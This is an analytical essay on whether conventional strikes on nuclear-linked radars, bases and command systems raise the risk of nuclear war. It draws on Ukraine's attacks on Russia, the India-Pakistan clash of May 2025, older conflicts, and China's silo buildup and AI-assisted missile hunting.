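Russia reacted more sharply to Ukraine's use of Western weapons than to its choice of targets. After Ukraine fired American and British missiles at ordinary military targets in Russia in November 2024, Russia struck Ukraine with the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads. *Escalation Management*, a paper from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that Putin wanted to decide for himself what counted as escalation. The Russian high command could have treated the strikes on radars and bomber bases as escalation, but chose to ignore them.

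Russia moved the bombers that survived Spiderweb to the major bases farthest from Ukraine, according to Trench Art's *Ukraine's Smuggled Drone Raid May Have Knocked Out an 8th Tu-95 Bomber*. After the raids on Engels, it moved bombers to Ukrainka, more than 6,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Satellite images from November 2026 show 37 Tu-95s and ten larger Tu-160s parked there in the open, according to BlackSeaNews' *Россия впервые перебросила на Дальний Восток все стратегические бомбардировщики из-за украинских ударов*. They can still fly back to European Russia within half a day to prepare for another raid, as a Ukrainian air force spokesman explained in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Strikes Put Russia's Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*.

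A state that fears a disarming strike spreads its bombers over many airfields, because one warhead can destroy everything on a single base. Russia did nearly the opposite by putting 47 bombers side by side, which makes sense only if it was worried about Ukrainian drones and not American missiles.

Using satellite images, Chapple and Krutov (2026) found that Russia had also moved air-defence units from several strategically important sites to other regions to stop Ukrainian drones. Both moves suggest that Moscow considered an American attack unlikely, but they don't prove it, since Russia would rely mostly on missiles to retaliate and may have been short of equipment.

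Russia's retaliation was conventional. In August 2026 Putin presented Russia's heavy missile and drone attacks as a response to Ukrainian long-range strikes. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 22, 2026* (2026) rejects this account because Russia had been carrying out such attacks since the invasion began in February 2022.

### Does Russian restraint prove Acton wrong?

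Acton argued two weeks after Armavir that the strikes had raised the risk of nuclear war even if nothing came of them. He worried less about the damage than about what Russia might expect next. If Ukraine treated all warning radars as fair targets, Moscow might fear losing more of them, and a government that doubts its own warning system is more likely to launch on a false alarm. Acton also worried that Moscow might think Washington had ordered the attack to prepare for a nuclear war. He was certain Washington had not, but Rogozin's remark shows that at least one Russian politician was willing to suggest something similar.

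Mark Massa, who wrote the earlier critique of entanglement theory with Matthew Kroenig, drew the opposite lesson in an Atlantic Council essay published days after Spiderweb. He wrote that analysts exaggerate the danger of conventional attacks on nuclear forces and called their logic "empirically unsupported". Spiderweb looked like the kind of attack that Russia's new doctrine was meant to cover, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

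Acton never predicted that such attacks would lead automatically to nuclear war, though Massa is right about anyone who thinks they do. In his essay, Acton called nuclear use a disproportionate and therefore unlikely response, and in Angry Planet's *Nuclear Warning Signs in Russia's War on Ukraine* he said that the Armavir attack "probably won't induce a nuclear war". If Russia reacted at all, he expected it to make threats or raise its alert levels. Russia did make a vague threat, but there is no public sign that it raised its alert levels.

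A few strikes without nuclear use cannot settle a disagreement about small risks. Suppose one analyst thinks such a strike has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to nuclear use, while another thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000. Both expect a strike to pass without nuclear use, so neither has much reason to change their mind when it does. It would take about 70 such strikes to shift the odds between the two estimates by a factor of two. If the chance were one in two, however, there would be only a 3% chance of getting through five strikes without nuclear use. The Ukrainian record is therefore good evidence against estimates as high as one in two, but it provides little evidence about whether the risk is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

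Massa and Acton disagree less than they seem to about what might follow a larger attack. Massa accepts that a state might use nuclear weapons to force an end to operations that threatened a large part of its arsenal. Gough (2025), in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, worries that Russian restraint could lead Ukraine towards such operations. If Kyiv concludes that Moscow tolerates attacks on nuclear forces in general, it may attack missile silos or submarine bases, which matter far more to Russian retaliation than bombers do. Gough also warns that inflated damage reports could increase the pressure on leaders to escalate. The claim of 41 aircraft circulated widely before anyone had checked it.

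American pressure may have limited the risk. Podvig suspects that after the radar attacks, Washington hinted to Kyiv that it should be careful with certain targets. If so, the lack of escalation does not show that a longer campaign against the radars would have been safe.

Acton used the radar strikes to argue that Washington should not further loosen its limits on how Ukraine used American weapons. But *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (2025), an article in International Affairs, judges that American policy had been too cautious since at least early 2023 and that this seriously harmed Ukraine, though it also sees a significant risk of escalation in the years ahead.

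Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Ukraine attacked Russia's strategic forces with conventional weapons despite Moscow's long-standing threat that such an attack could bring a nuclear response. Acton had seen the same weakness in the American threat of 2018.

### What an attack by Ukraine leaves untested

There is clear evidence for only the first step of the four-step chain. Ukraine damaged a Russian warning radar, and it may have done so for conventional reasons. There is very little evidence of the second step, Russian fear of a disarming strike. A few remarks about American involvement don't establish that fear, and Russia's handling of its bombers and air defences is evidence against it. Nothing public shows that Russia became readier to launch on warning or delegated launch authority. That is weaker evidence against either change than it may seem,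 because governments hide such decisions, as the United States did for decades with Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders.

The attacker's identity also matters. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not follow an attack on a radar with a disarming strike. Russian leaders could fear such a strike only if they believed that the United States was behind the attack and was willing to start a nuclear war for Ukraine's sake. If American missiles had hit Armavir during a war between Russia and NATO, Russian leaders would not have needed to make those assumptions, because the country that disabled the radar would also have had submarines able to strike through the resulting gap in warning coverage.

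As far as anyone outside Russia knows, no serious alarm reached Russian officers while the Armavir radars were out of action, so they have not had to judge a rocket from the south without those radars. The similar rocket that led Yeltsin to open his nuclear briefcase in 1995 came from the north, where the radars were working.

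## India and Pakistan in May 2025, and earlier wars that stayed conventional

Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up its strikes on Russian radars, but India and Pakistan both have them. In May 2025 they fired missiles and drones at each other for four days without using nuclear weapons, though India hit an air base close to the offices that run Pakistan's nuclear forces. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Pakistan had about 170 warheads, and the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* gives India about the same number.

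### Four days of missiles and drones

On 22 April 2025 terrorists killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it linked to militant groups, avoiding military targets. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets that night, and there is evidence for up to four.

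*Four Days in May* (2025), a reconstruction of the conflict by the Stimson Center think tank, lists several firsts. India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time. Both sides also attacked each other's territory with drones. No piloted aircraft seems to have crossed the border.

On the nights of 7 and 8 May Pakistan sent waves of drones into India. India replied with drones that home in on radars, and claimed to have knocked out an air-defence radar at Lahore and then a second radar. Pakistan publicly denied sending any drones until the last night of the fighting, and its chief military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". So what Indian officials described as a measured reply looked to the Pakistani public like an unprovoked attack on the country's two largest cities.

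The heaviest exchange came on the night of 9 May. At about 2:30 a.m. Pakistani time, Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base at Rawalpindi, and the explosions were loud enough to wake people in Islamabad. India attacked at least eleven sites that night, including air bases, command centres and radars. Commercial satellite images confirm damage at most of the air bases, but the Stimson Center found none confirming the strikes on three radar sites. Pakistan fired Fatah-1 and Fatah-2 ballistic missiles at Indian bases and claimed major damage. Images show almost no damage, so most of the missiles probably missed or were intercepted.

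### How close India came to Pakistan's nuclear command

Nur Khan shares a large military compound with the Strategic Plans Division, which controls the movement of Pakistan's nuclear forces and passes on orders to use them. An American official told the New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was losing its nuclear command, and that Pakistan could have read the strike on Nur Khan as a warning that India could destroy that command (reported in The Week, 2025).

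The division's offices are more than a kilometre from the air base, though, and nobody has shown that India aimed at them. India did want to frighten Pakistan's leaders. At a briefing afterwards, an Indian air marshal mentioned the strike and added, "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad", using the compound's name. But India could threaten the capital without meaning to attack the nuclear command there.

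Indian media reported that intelligence officers had intercepted messages in which Pakistanis worried that India would attack their command systems next. If the report is accurate, it is better evidence for the second step of the four-step chain than anything from Ukraine's strikes on Russia. But the report comes from one side of a war that both sides claimed to have won, and no outsider has seen the messages.

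India also hit bases that may have a nuclear role. Kristensen and colleagues found repair contracts for the bases at Sargodha and Masroor. Analysts once thought the F-16s at Sargodha could carry nuclear bombs, and the Mirage jets at Masroor probably can. Masroor was not among the eleven targets India named.

Another disputed target is the Kirana Hills near Sargodha, which have underground entrances that may lead to weapon and missile storage. India denies hitting them. Kristensen and colleagues cite local videos that suggest at least one explosion there, and think it may have been unintentional. The Stimson Center considers the evidence minimal and notes that at least one circulating video came from another war.

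### Thirty seconds to judge a missile

Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that a BrahMos cruise missile had hit Nur Khan and that the military had "just 30 or 45 seconds" to judge whether it was nuclear. He warned that a mistake could have started a nuclear war, according to Outlook India's *Pakistan PM's Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike*.

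He had an obvious reason to make India look reckless, but the timing is physically plausible. Because of the Earth's curve, a radar h₁ metres above flat ground can first detect a missile flying at h₂ metres when it is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres away. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 15, that is 34 kilometres. A BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, about 950 metres a second, and would cover that distance in about 36 seconds. Hills would shorten the warning, and a radar on an aircraft would lengthen it.

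Thirty seconds is far too short for launch on warning, so Pakistan would have known whether the missile was nuclear before anyone could fire back. This supports what Kroenig and Massa argue, that a state under attack from a dual-use weapon rarely has time to launch before the weapon lands. Pakistan may be slower to launch than most states. A former head of its missile complex said in 2013 that the country stored each warhead in three or four parts at different places and would assemble it only at the last moment.

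If that is still true, Pakistan would have to ride out a sudden attack, which protects it against launching on a false alarm. Keeping the weapons in parts also gives Pakistan a reason to assemble them early in a war, before India hits the places where the parts are stored. The more likely danger on 10 May was therefore that Pakistan would decide over the following hours to prepare nuclear weapons, in case the next missiles hit the Strategic Plans Division.

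### The announced and denied meeting

At about 7:30 that morning, Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the civilian and military body that decides on nuclear use. Three hours later the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said on television that no meeting had happened and none was planned, as Reuters' *Pakistan minister denies nuclear body meeting after offensive launched on India* (2025) reported.

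The announcement may have been a message to Washington. According to the Stimson Center, Pakistan sometimes changed its nuclear readiness in past crises mainly so that the Americans would notice. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, around the time of the announcement, but it is unclear which came first. By the time of Asif's denial, Pakistan was probably already seeking a ceasefire.

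American officials had become worried earlier. CNN reported that new "alarming intelligence" led Vice President Vance to telephone the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, at about 9:30 p.m. in India on 9 May, more than five hours before the strike on Nur Khan. The New York Times reported instead that the strike itself raised American fears. The Stimson Center finds CNN's timing more convincing but does not know what the intelligence was. Pakistan may have been preparing conventional ballistic missiles, or it may have changed the readiness of its nuclear forces. If it did change their readiness, it did so after India attacked air-defence radars and before India attacked Nur Khan.

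The two countries' directors of military operations have a hotline. According to an Indian timeline, the Pakistani officer first tried to call at 9:15 a.m. Indian time on 10 May, but his counterpart did not pick up. At 3:30 p.m. they agreed to stop fighting, and President Trump announced the ceasefire about two hours later. Indian officials say the two countries settled the ceasefire between themselves, but the Stimson Center says the United States played a major role, especially in the final hours.

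### The missile India fired by accident

Three years earlier, on 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It came down near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the country. Analysts generally identified it as a BrahMos. It had no warhead and killed nobody.

Pakistan's air force began tracking the missile while it was still over India but had only minutes to work out what it was. India did not immediately tell Pakistan what had happened. Two days later it announced that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental launch, and in August it dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

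Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation but did not fire back. A single missile heading for farmland did not look much like the start of a war, and a ceasefire in Kashmir had held for more than a year. Pakistan's radars were also intact, so officers could watch the missile's whole flight and see that no others followed.

If the accidental launch of 2022 had happened in the early hours of 10 May 2025, it would have been much harder to recognise as an accident. Indian missiles were already hitting Pakistani bases, and a stray one coming down near the Strategic Plans Division would have looked deliberate. An Indian apology two days later would not have helped. The 2022 launch shows that procedures for handling a modern missile can fail badly enough to send it into another nuclear state, but it does not show how often this happens or that nuclear missiles would be as easy to fire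 by mistake.

### Pakistan's separate rocket force

In August 2025 Pakistan's prime minister announced an Army Rocket Force Command, which Dawn's *New 'rocket force' to bolster strike capability* describes as a way to strike deep into India without using nuclear weapons. The command answers to army headquarters, not to the National Command Authority. The Diplomat (2025) reports that the command's headquarters will be in a different place from the existing nuclear and conventional command centres, to avoid entanglement with them.

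Pakistan used to describe several of its missiles as dual-capable while keeping them under its nuclear authority. According to a commentary in The News, a Pakistani newspaper, it had held back from using them with conventional warheads. With a separate force, Pakistan can now fire conventional missiles without involving its nuclear commanders. According to South Asian Voices (2025), the new force also suggests that Pakistan would answer conventional missile strikes on its bases in kind, so such strikes alone would not cross its nuclear threshold.

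Pakistan's nuclear and conventional missiles can look alike on an Indian radar, even though they have separate commanders. In May 2025, Pakistan tested the Abdali, a ballistic missile that it says can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and gave its range as 450 kilometres instead of the earlier 180. It has since extended the range of its conventional missiles too. Geo News' *Pakistan successfully test-fires hypersonic ballistic missile* (2026) covers an October test of a longer-range Fatah-2, days after a test of a longer-range Fatah-4 cruise missile. In November the army tested the supersonic Fatah-3, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan Army successfully tests Fatah-3 supersonic cruise missile* (2026). An Indian officer who sees a missile with a range of several hundred kilometres has to rely on Pakistan's statements about which kind of warhead it carries.

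Kristensen and colleagues, who study satellite images of Pakistani bases, find it particularly hard to tell conventional missile bases from nuclear ones. Another article in South Asian Voices suggests that Pakistan may move some dual-capable missiles to the new rocket force. If India attacked that force at the start of a war, it could destroy nuclear launchers by mistake.

The rocket force therefore makes an order to fire conventional missiles less likely to be mistaken for a nuclear one, but it gives India more reason to attack targets that may be nuclear. It may also make the next war worse from the first day. South Asian Voices predicts wider strikes on military and industrial targets, with less time to stop them.

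Authority over Pakistan's nuclear weapons has also changed. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 created the post of Chief of Defence Forces, which Munir now holds. The Week (2026), an Indian magazine, reports that he heads the Strategic Plans Division and in effect controls the arsenal. If so, Pakistan depends more on one man and has more reason to decide in advance who would take over if India killed him.

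### The sceptics' older cases

Besides objecting to the logic of "use it or lose it", Kroenig and Massa argue that states have used dual-use weapons near or against nuclear-armed enemies for decades without causing nuclear escalation. They wrote four years before the May 2025 war, but they would probably see it as further support for this argument.

Their first Cold War example is American strategic bombers. In the 1950s, versions fitted with cameras regularly flew over sensitive Soviet sites, and Soviet fighters shot some down. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American B-29 and B-45 bombers over Korea while American leaders were making nuclear threats. Moscow could not tell whether a given bomber carried a nuclear weapon, but it did not respond with nuclear weapons.

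In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States attacked Iraq with B-52 bombers and Tomahawk cruise missiles, both of which could carry nuclear weapons. Iraq fired Scud missiles, which could carry chemical warheads, at Israel and at American forces. No country escalated because it mistook these strikes for nuclear or chemical ones. The American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's command system early in the war, yet Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.

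India bombed Pakistani forces with nuclear-capable Mirage 2000s in the Kargil war of 1999, after Pakistani troops had crossed into Indian-held Kashmir. It used Mirages again in 2002 and 2019. Indian sources claim that Pakistan also flew nuclear-capable F-16s and Mirages in 2019. All these clashes stayed limited.

### Did these cases meet the theory's conditions?

Most of these cases involve a state flying a dual-use aircraft, whereas Acton's scenario begins with an attack on dual-use sensors or communications. A Soviet officer watching one American bomber still had working radars and a link to Moscow. As far as anyone knows, India and Pakistan also had working radars and communications in 1999 and 2019.

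| Case | Were both sides nuclear-armed? | Attack on warning or command systems | Nuclear threats or changes in readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| American flights and Korea, 1950s | Yes | None cited | American verbal threats |
| Gulf War, 1991 | No, Iraq had chemical weapons | Severe damage to Iraq's command system | Threats of nuclear retaliation against Iraq |
| Kargil, 1999 | Yes | None cited | India reportedly readied nuclear weapons |
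| India and Pakistan, 2002 | Yes | None cited | None cited |
| India and Pakistan, 2019 | Yes | None cited | Pakistan convened its nuclear authority |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Yes | Air-defence radars, and a base near the nuclear command | Pakistan announced, then denied, a meeting |

The Gulf War comes closest to the scenario in one respect, because the coalition attacked a command system on a large scale. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Kroenig and Massa call the war "an imperfect analogue". Saddam also had a strong reason to hold back, since using chemical weapons might have brought nuclear retaliation. Although the case was chosen to show that nothing happened, it included pre-delegation, the third step of the chain. Iraq later told UN weapons inspectors that it had given its commanders advance authority to fire chemical and biological missiles if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad.

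Kroenig and Massa concede that nuclear powers have never fought a large war with each other, and that no dual-use weapon has been in a plausible position to disarm a nuclear state. According to the theory, the danger is greatest under these conditions. Their cases still refute a crude version of the theory, that any nuclear-capable bomber near a border might provoke a nuclear strike.

May 2025 is a better test than the older cases because India attacked radars and struck close to the nuclear command of Pakistan, which has a smaller conventional force. But the radars were for air defence, and Pakistan has no network for detecting nuclear missiles comparable to the American or Russian one. India also used a limited number of weapons on each target and stopped after four days.

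### What six quiet crises can show about a rare event

Suppose that every crisis of this kind has the same probability p of leading to nuclear use, and that the crises are independent. The chance that n of them all pass quietly is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common statistical rule treats a value of p as ruled out if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

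| Crises without nuclear use | Highest risk per crisis not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

The six cases in the earlier table cannot rule out a risk as high as 39% per crisis. If we count only the Gulf War and May 2025, the two that included attacks on radars or command systems, the figure is 78%. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, because leaders have very strong motives not to start a nuclear war. Kroenig and Massa's logical argument therefore lowers the estimate much more than their historical evidence does.

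Counting each American reconnaissance flight as a separate case would make the list longer. Hundreds of uneventful flights would be good evidence that a lone aircraft is unlikely to start a nuclear war, but they would provide little evidence about what happens when a state loses its radars, because that is a different event.

Even a small risk of nuclear use in each crisis adds up over many crises. If the true risk were 2% per crisis, the chance of at least one nuclear use over 20 crises would be 33%.

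The assumption that the risk is constant is also doubtful. India and Pakistan used weapons in 2025 that neither had used against the other in 2019, and the Stimson Center expects their crises to keep getting more severe. If American diplomacy helped end the fighting, the risk would be higher in a crisis that the United States ignored.

The evidence also has a selection problem, because governments that fear escalation may avoid attacking an enemy's nuclear command. The wars available for study are therefore mostly ones in which at least one side held back, and they cannot show what would happen without that restraint. They may still support Kroenig and Massa's suggestion that entanglement makes attackers more careful. India's statement that it had not hit the Kirana Hills fits that suggestion, since India had an interest in Pakistan believing that the nuclear sites were off limits.

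### Do alerts count as evidence?

Nuclear use is too rare to test the theory directly. The theory mainly predicts changes in readiness, which happen more often, but a study that records only nuclear use would miss them.

It is hard to tell why a state raised its readiness. Pakistan convened its National Command Authority in February 2019 after Indian jets bombed a site near Balakot, and a senior official then told India to "wait for that surprise". Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state at the time, later wrote that the two countries had come close to a nuclear war. But officials who announce a meeting to the press want it to be noticed, so the meeting may be a bargaining move rather than a sign that they expect to be disarmed. Secret preparations are better evidence of fear, but outsiders rarely learn of them until years later.

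The 1999 Kargil war may be such a case. Kroenig and Massa write that neither India nor Pakistan suspected an impending nuclear attack when the other flew nuclear-capable aircraft. They give no evidence of what the leaders believed, and one of their footnotes cites a 2019 Indian Express article on how India readied nuclear weapons for its Mirages during the war. If the article is right, a conventional war led India to prepare nuclear weapons without any known attack on shared warning systems. One of the sceptics' examples of calm would then have included a secret step towards nuclear use, though this would not show that entanglement caused it.

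## China's move towards launch on warning

For decades China planned to ride out a nuclear attack and then retaliate. It had a small arsenal, generally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), China had about 290 warheads in 2019, mostly on missiles that could not reach the American mainland. It now has about 620, and since 2020 it has built about 320 missile silos in three desert fields.

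The US Department of Defense thinks China is also building the means to fire those missiles before an incoming attack lands. Fear of a disarming strike may have prompted this change, even though nobody has attacked China's nuclear forces or the systems that command them.

### How a conventional war could threaten China's deterrent

In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge asked whether a conventional war with the United States could lead China to use nuclear weapons even though Washington did not want to provoke it. She was worried about "conventional counterforce", the use of conventional weapons to destroy or endanger part of a nuclear force. She updated the argument for a US congressional commission in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (2021), focusing mainly on a war over Taiwan.

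In such a war the United States would want to destroy the missiles that threatened its ships and bases. One of them, the DF-21, comes in nuclear and conventional versions. Different brigades seem to operate the two versions from different places, but the brigades belong to the same bases and may share roads, supply depots and perhaps command networks. Their launch sites also look the same, so an American attack meant only for the conventional brigades might damage the nuclear ones too.

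The DF-26 is even harder to attack safely, because crews can reportedly swap its conventional warhead for a nuclear one at short notice. It can reach Guam and may be accurate enough to hit a moving aircraft carrier, so the United States would have a strong reason to attack it early.

Talmadge expects similar problems at sea and in the air. China uses the same very-low-frequency transmitters on shore to reach its attack submarines and its nuclear missile submarines. The transmitters are large, fixed and easy to find. If the United States knocked them out to win the naval battle, China's leaders could no longer send orders to the missile submarines. The United States would probably also sink attack submarines that protect the missile submarines, and destroy radars and air defences on the mainland, opening corridors that American aircraft could later use to reach nuclear bases.

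Chinese leaders might tolerate any one of these losses. Even after all of them, China would still have several brigades of intercontinental missiles far to the west of the fighting. But Talmadge thinks the losses together could look like the start of a campaign to disarm China, particularly since American forces routinely try to blind an enemy and Beijing would not know clearly what had survived. China might then fire a nuclear weapon over the sea, or at the American air bases that most threatened its missiles, to force an end to the war. She calls the risk "very low in absolute terms" and says this response is her own deduction, since Chinese experts often deny that their country would bargain with nuclear weapons in this way.

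This is the crisis instability that Acton described, applied to each target in turn. It also explains the second step of the four-step chain better than the American satellite scenario did, because China has fewer weapons than the United States and more reason to doubt that enough of them would survive.

Talmadge's historical evidence comes from 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards and the fighting escalated more than Beijing had expected. Moscow made thinly veiled nuclear threats. Chinese leaders dismissed them at first, then learned that Soviet officials had talked to other countries about plans for a nuclear attack. Three times they became convinced that an attack was imminent. They suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons. China put its nuclear forces on alert, although its liquid-fuelled missiles were prone to accidents.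 Archives later showed that Moscow had not meant to carry out its threats.

The 1969 crisis is good evidence that Chinese leaders can go from complacency to alarm within months and then raise their alert levels. It is weaker evidence of the risks of entanglement, because explicit nuclear threats caused the alarm, not damage to shared systems.

### Why many experts expect the war to stay conventional

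Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, had put the odds of a nuclear exchange with China "somewhere between nil and zero". He defended that view in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018). He objected that Talmadge assumes an immediate, full-scale American assault on the mainland. He also pointed out that China's intercontinental missiles are physically separate from its conventional forces and that American planners avoid nuclear targets. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, published in International Security, also judges the risk "extremely low". It considers three routes to nuclear use: "use it or lose it", an unauthorised or accidental launch, and an American attempt at damage limitation.

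Blair is persuasive about the intercontinental missiles. But planners can't avoid the nuclear DF-26s if any DF-26 may be nuclear, and they can't cut off the attack submarines without cutting off the missile submarines too. His objection is strongest if a president limits the war from the start, for example by sparing targets on the mainland. American commanders would then have to accept more losses at sea.

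Many Chinese strategists agree with Blair about the odds, but for a different reason. The political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel interviewed 24 members of China's nuclear strategy community for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019). According to The World (2019), most of the experts thought a limited nuclear war was practically impossible. They expected that once one country had used a nuclear weapon, both would feel pressure to escalate quickly before they lost their main arsenals. Since nobody could win such a war, they thought neither side would start one.

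Cunningham and Fravel trace this confidence that a war would stay conventional partly to China's long habit of planning nuclear and conventional war separately, and partly to its other ways to pressure an enemy, including space weapons, cyberattacks and conventional missiles. They worry that people with this confidence may not notice that a war is about to go nuclear. American experts worry more about accidental escalation but are more confident that a nuclear war could stay limited. The United States might therefore fire one or two nuclear weapons and expect a pause, while China might take them as the start of an all-out war.

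China's other ways of pressuring an enemy could also set off Acton's scenario. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) says that China almost certainly plans to attack satellites in a war with the United States, and that it probably regards lasers as helpful for controlling escalation because it can adjust how much harm they do. A Chinese officer might dazzle an American satellite because that seemed restrained, but if it was an early-warning satellite, Washington might not see the attack that way.

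The same report finds that China is probably developing nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons for limited counterstrikes on military targets. That fits poorly with the belief that a limited nuclear war is impossible. The experts and the military planners may disagree, or opinion may have changed since the interviews.

### Could AI find China's mobile missiles?

Truck-mounted missiles survive by moving and hiding. American forces failed to find Iraq's mobile Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and many people concluded that mobile missiles were almost impossible to hunt. Talmadge doubts that this reassures Beijing, because China's intercontinental missiles are bigger and less mobile than Scuds and the United States has probably watched them closely in peacetime.

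In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) argues that AI could make mobile missiles much easier to hunt. Because no single satellite or drone would be enough, AI would combine satellite images, drone video, phone signals, data from hacked computers and reports from spies. It would also decide where to look next and pass the locations it found to fast missiles.

Chinese military researchers share this fear. In November 2026 Chris Buckley of the New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies, and *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two of them, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that the United States might cut its decision-making time from between 15 and 30 minutes to "90 seconds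 or less". The American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry. This many studies are good evidence of what Chinese military researchers worry about, but not of what Xi Jinping believes. Researchers everywhere also have reasons to stress threats that their own field could help to meet.

Speed matters so much because the area in which a launcher could be hiding grows with the square of the time since a satellite last saw it. If the launcher drives at speed v for time t, it could be anywhere within a circle of area π(vt)². At 40 kilometres an hour, that area is about 5,000 square kilometres after an hour, but only about 35 after five minutes.

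The last column of the table assumes that one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. The real distance depends on the warhead and the terrain.

| Time since the last sighting | Area to search (sq km) | Fewest warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 | 2 |
| 15 minutes, roughly the flight of a missile from a nearby submarine | 314 | 12 |
| 30 minutes, roughly the flight of a land-based missile from the United States | 1,257 | 45 |
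| 48 minutes, the average gap with 30 satellite passes a day | 3,217 | 114 |
| 1 hour | 5,027 | 178 |
| 4 hours, the average gap with 6 satellite passes a day | 80,425 | 2,845 |

These areas are upper limits, because launchers mostly keep to roads and cannot drive straight in every direction. The satellite figures come from *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), which reports that one American company, Planet, could photograph a given place about six times a day with 21 satellites and planned to reach 30. With six passes a day, an attacker who relied on those satellites alone would need more warheads for one launcher than the roughly 1,800 the United States has deployed.

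AI helps mainly by shortening the delay between taking a picture and recognising a launcher in it. If software needs a minute where analysts need an hour, the attacker can start searching before the launcher has moved far, so the search area is much smaller. But AI can't make up for gaps in satellite coverage. The launcher can also keep moving while the missile is in flight, so the attacker would have to keep tracking it and steer the missile towards it.

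China can make its mobile launchers even harder to track by keeping them in tunnels or hiding them among decoys. Cloud also blocks ordinary cameras, though not radar satellites. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, calculated that tracking mobile launchers by radar would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. It found that cheap countermeasures, some already available, could defeat even that system. His *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) criticizes other scholars for assuming that launcher crews will behave carelessly, and so vastly underestimating how hard the crews would be to track.

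The cost estimate may already be partly out of date. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of launching a kilogram into low orbit at about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on a SpaceX Falcon Heavy. They expect the price to fall further, but cheaper launches would not solve the problem of tunnels.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that an attacker also has to find every launcher. Suppose China has 100 mobile launchers and the United States has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average ten would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.003%. Even at 99% per launcher, that chance would be only 37%.

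This calculation assumes that each launcher is found or missed independently of the others. But if Chinese crews found a decoy that fooled the software, it might save most of the force at once, and a hacker who got into the network that sends the launchers their orders might locate most of them at once. China therefore has reason to worry about its command network as much as about satellites.

American missile defences make Beijing's position worse, because they would have to stop only the few Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike. Chinese planners also have to think about the tracking systems of the 2030s, since new missiles take years to build. The United States probably could not reliably disarm China with conventional or nuclear weapons today, but Beijing can reasonably worry that it might come closer in future.

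### More than 100 loaded silos

Silos are an odd response to this fear because they can't be hidden. They make more sense if China plans to launch the missiles before an attack lands.

The Department of Defense reports that China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with DF-31 missiles, which use solid fuel and so need no fuelling before launch. It thinks that they are very likely there for an early warning counterstrike. It also describes the rest of the system:

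- Infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. China added two satellites that probably do this work in 2024 and early 2025.
- Large ground radars can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away and probably can confirm the satellite alert.
- In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. A launch on warning would require them to do the same from the silo fields.

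The Department of Defense says only that China "probably made progress" towards this capability in 2024, and expects it to keep practising for the rest of the decade. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) reports that Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images of the three silo fields to confirm that China has loaded 100 silos. Korda accepts that the figure may come from spies or intercepted messages. Corruption may also have slowed the programme, since some silos had lids that did not work properly and Xi has dismissed several commanders of the missile force.

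China would have a reason to build silos even if it meant to ride out an attack before retaliating. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each of 320 silos would use 640, more than a third of the American warheads now deployed. The satellites, the radars and the rapid-launch test are therefore better evidence of a move to launch on warning than the silos are.

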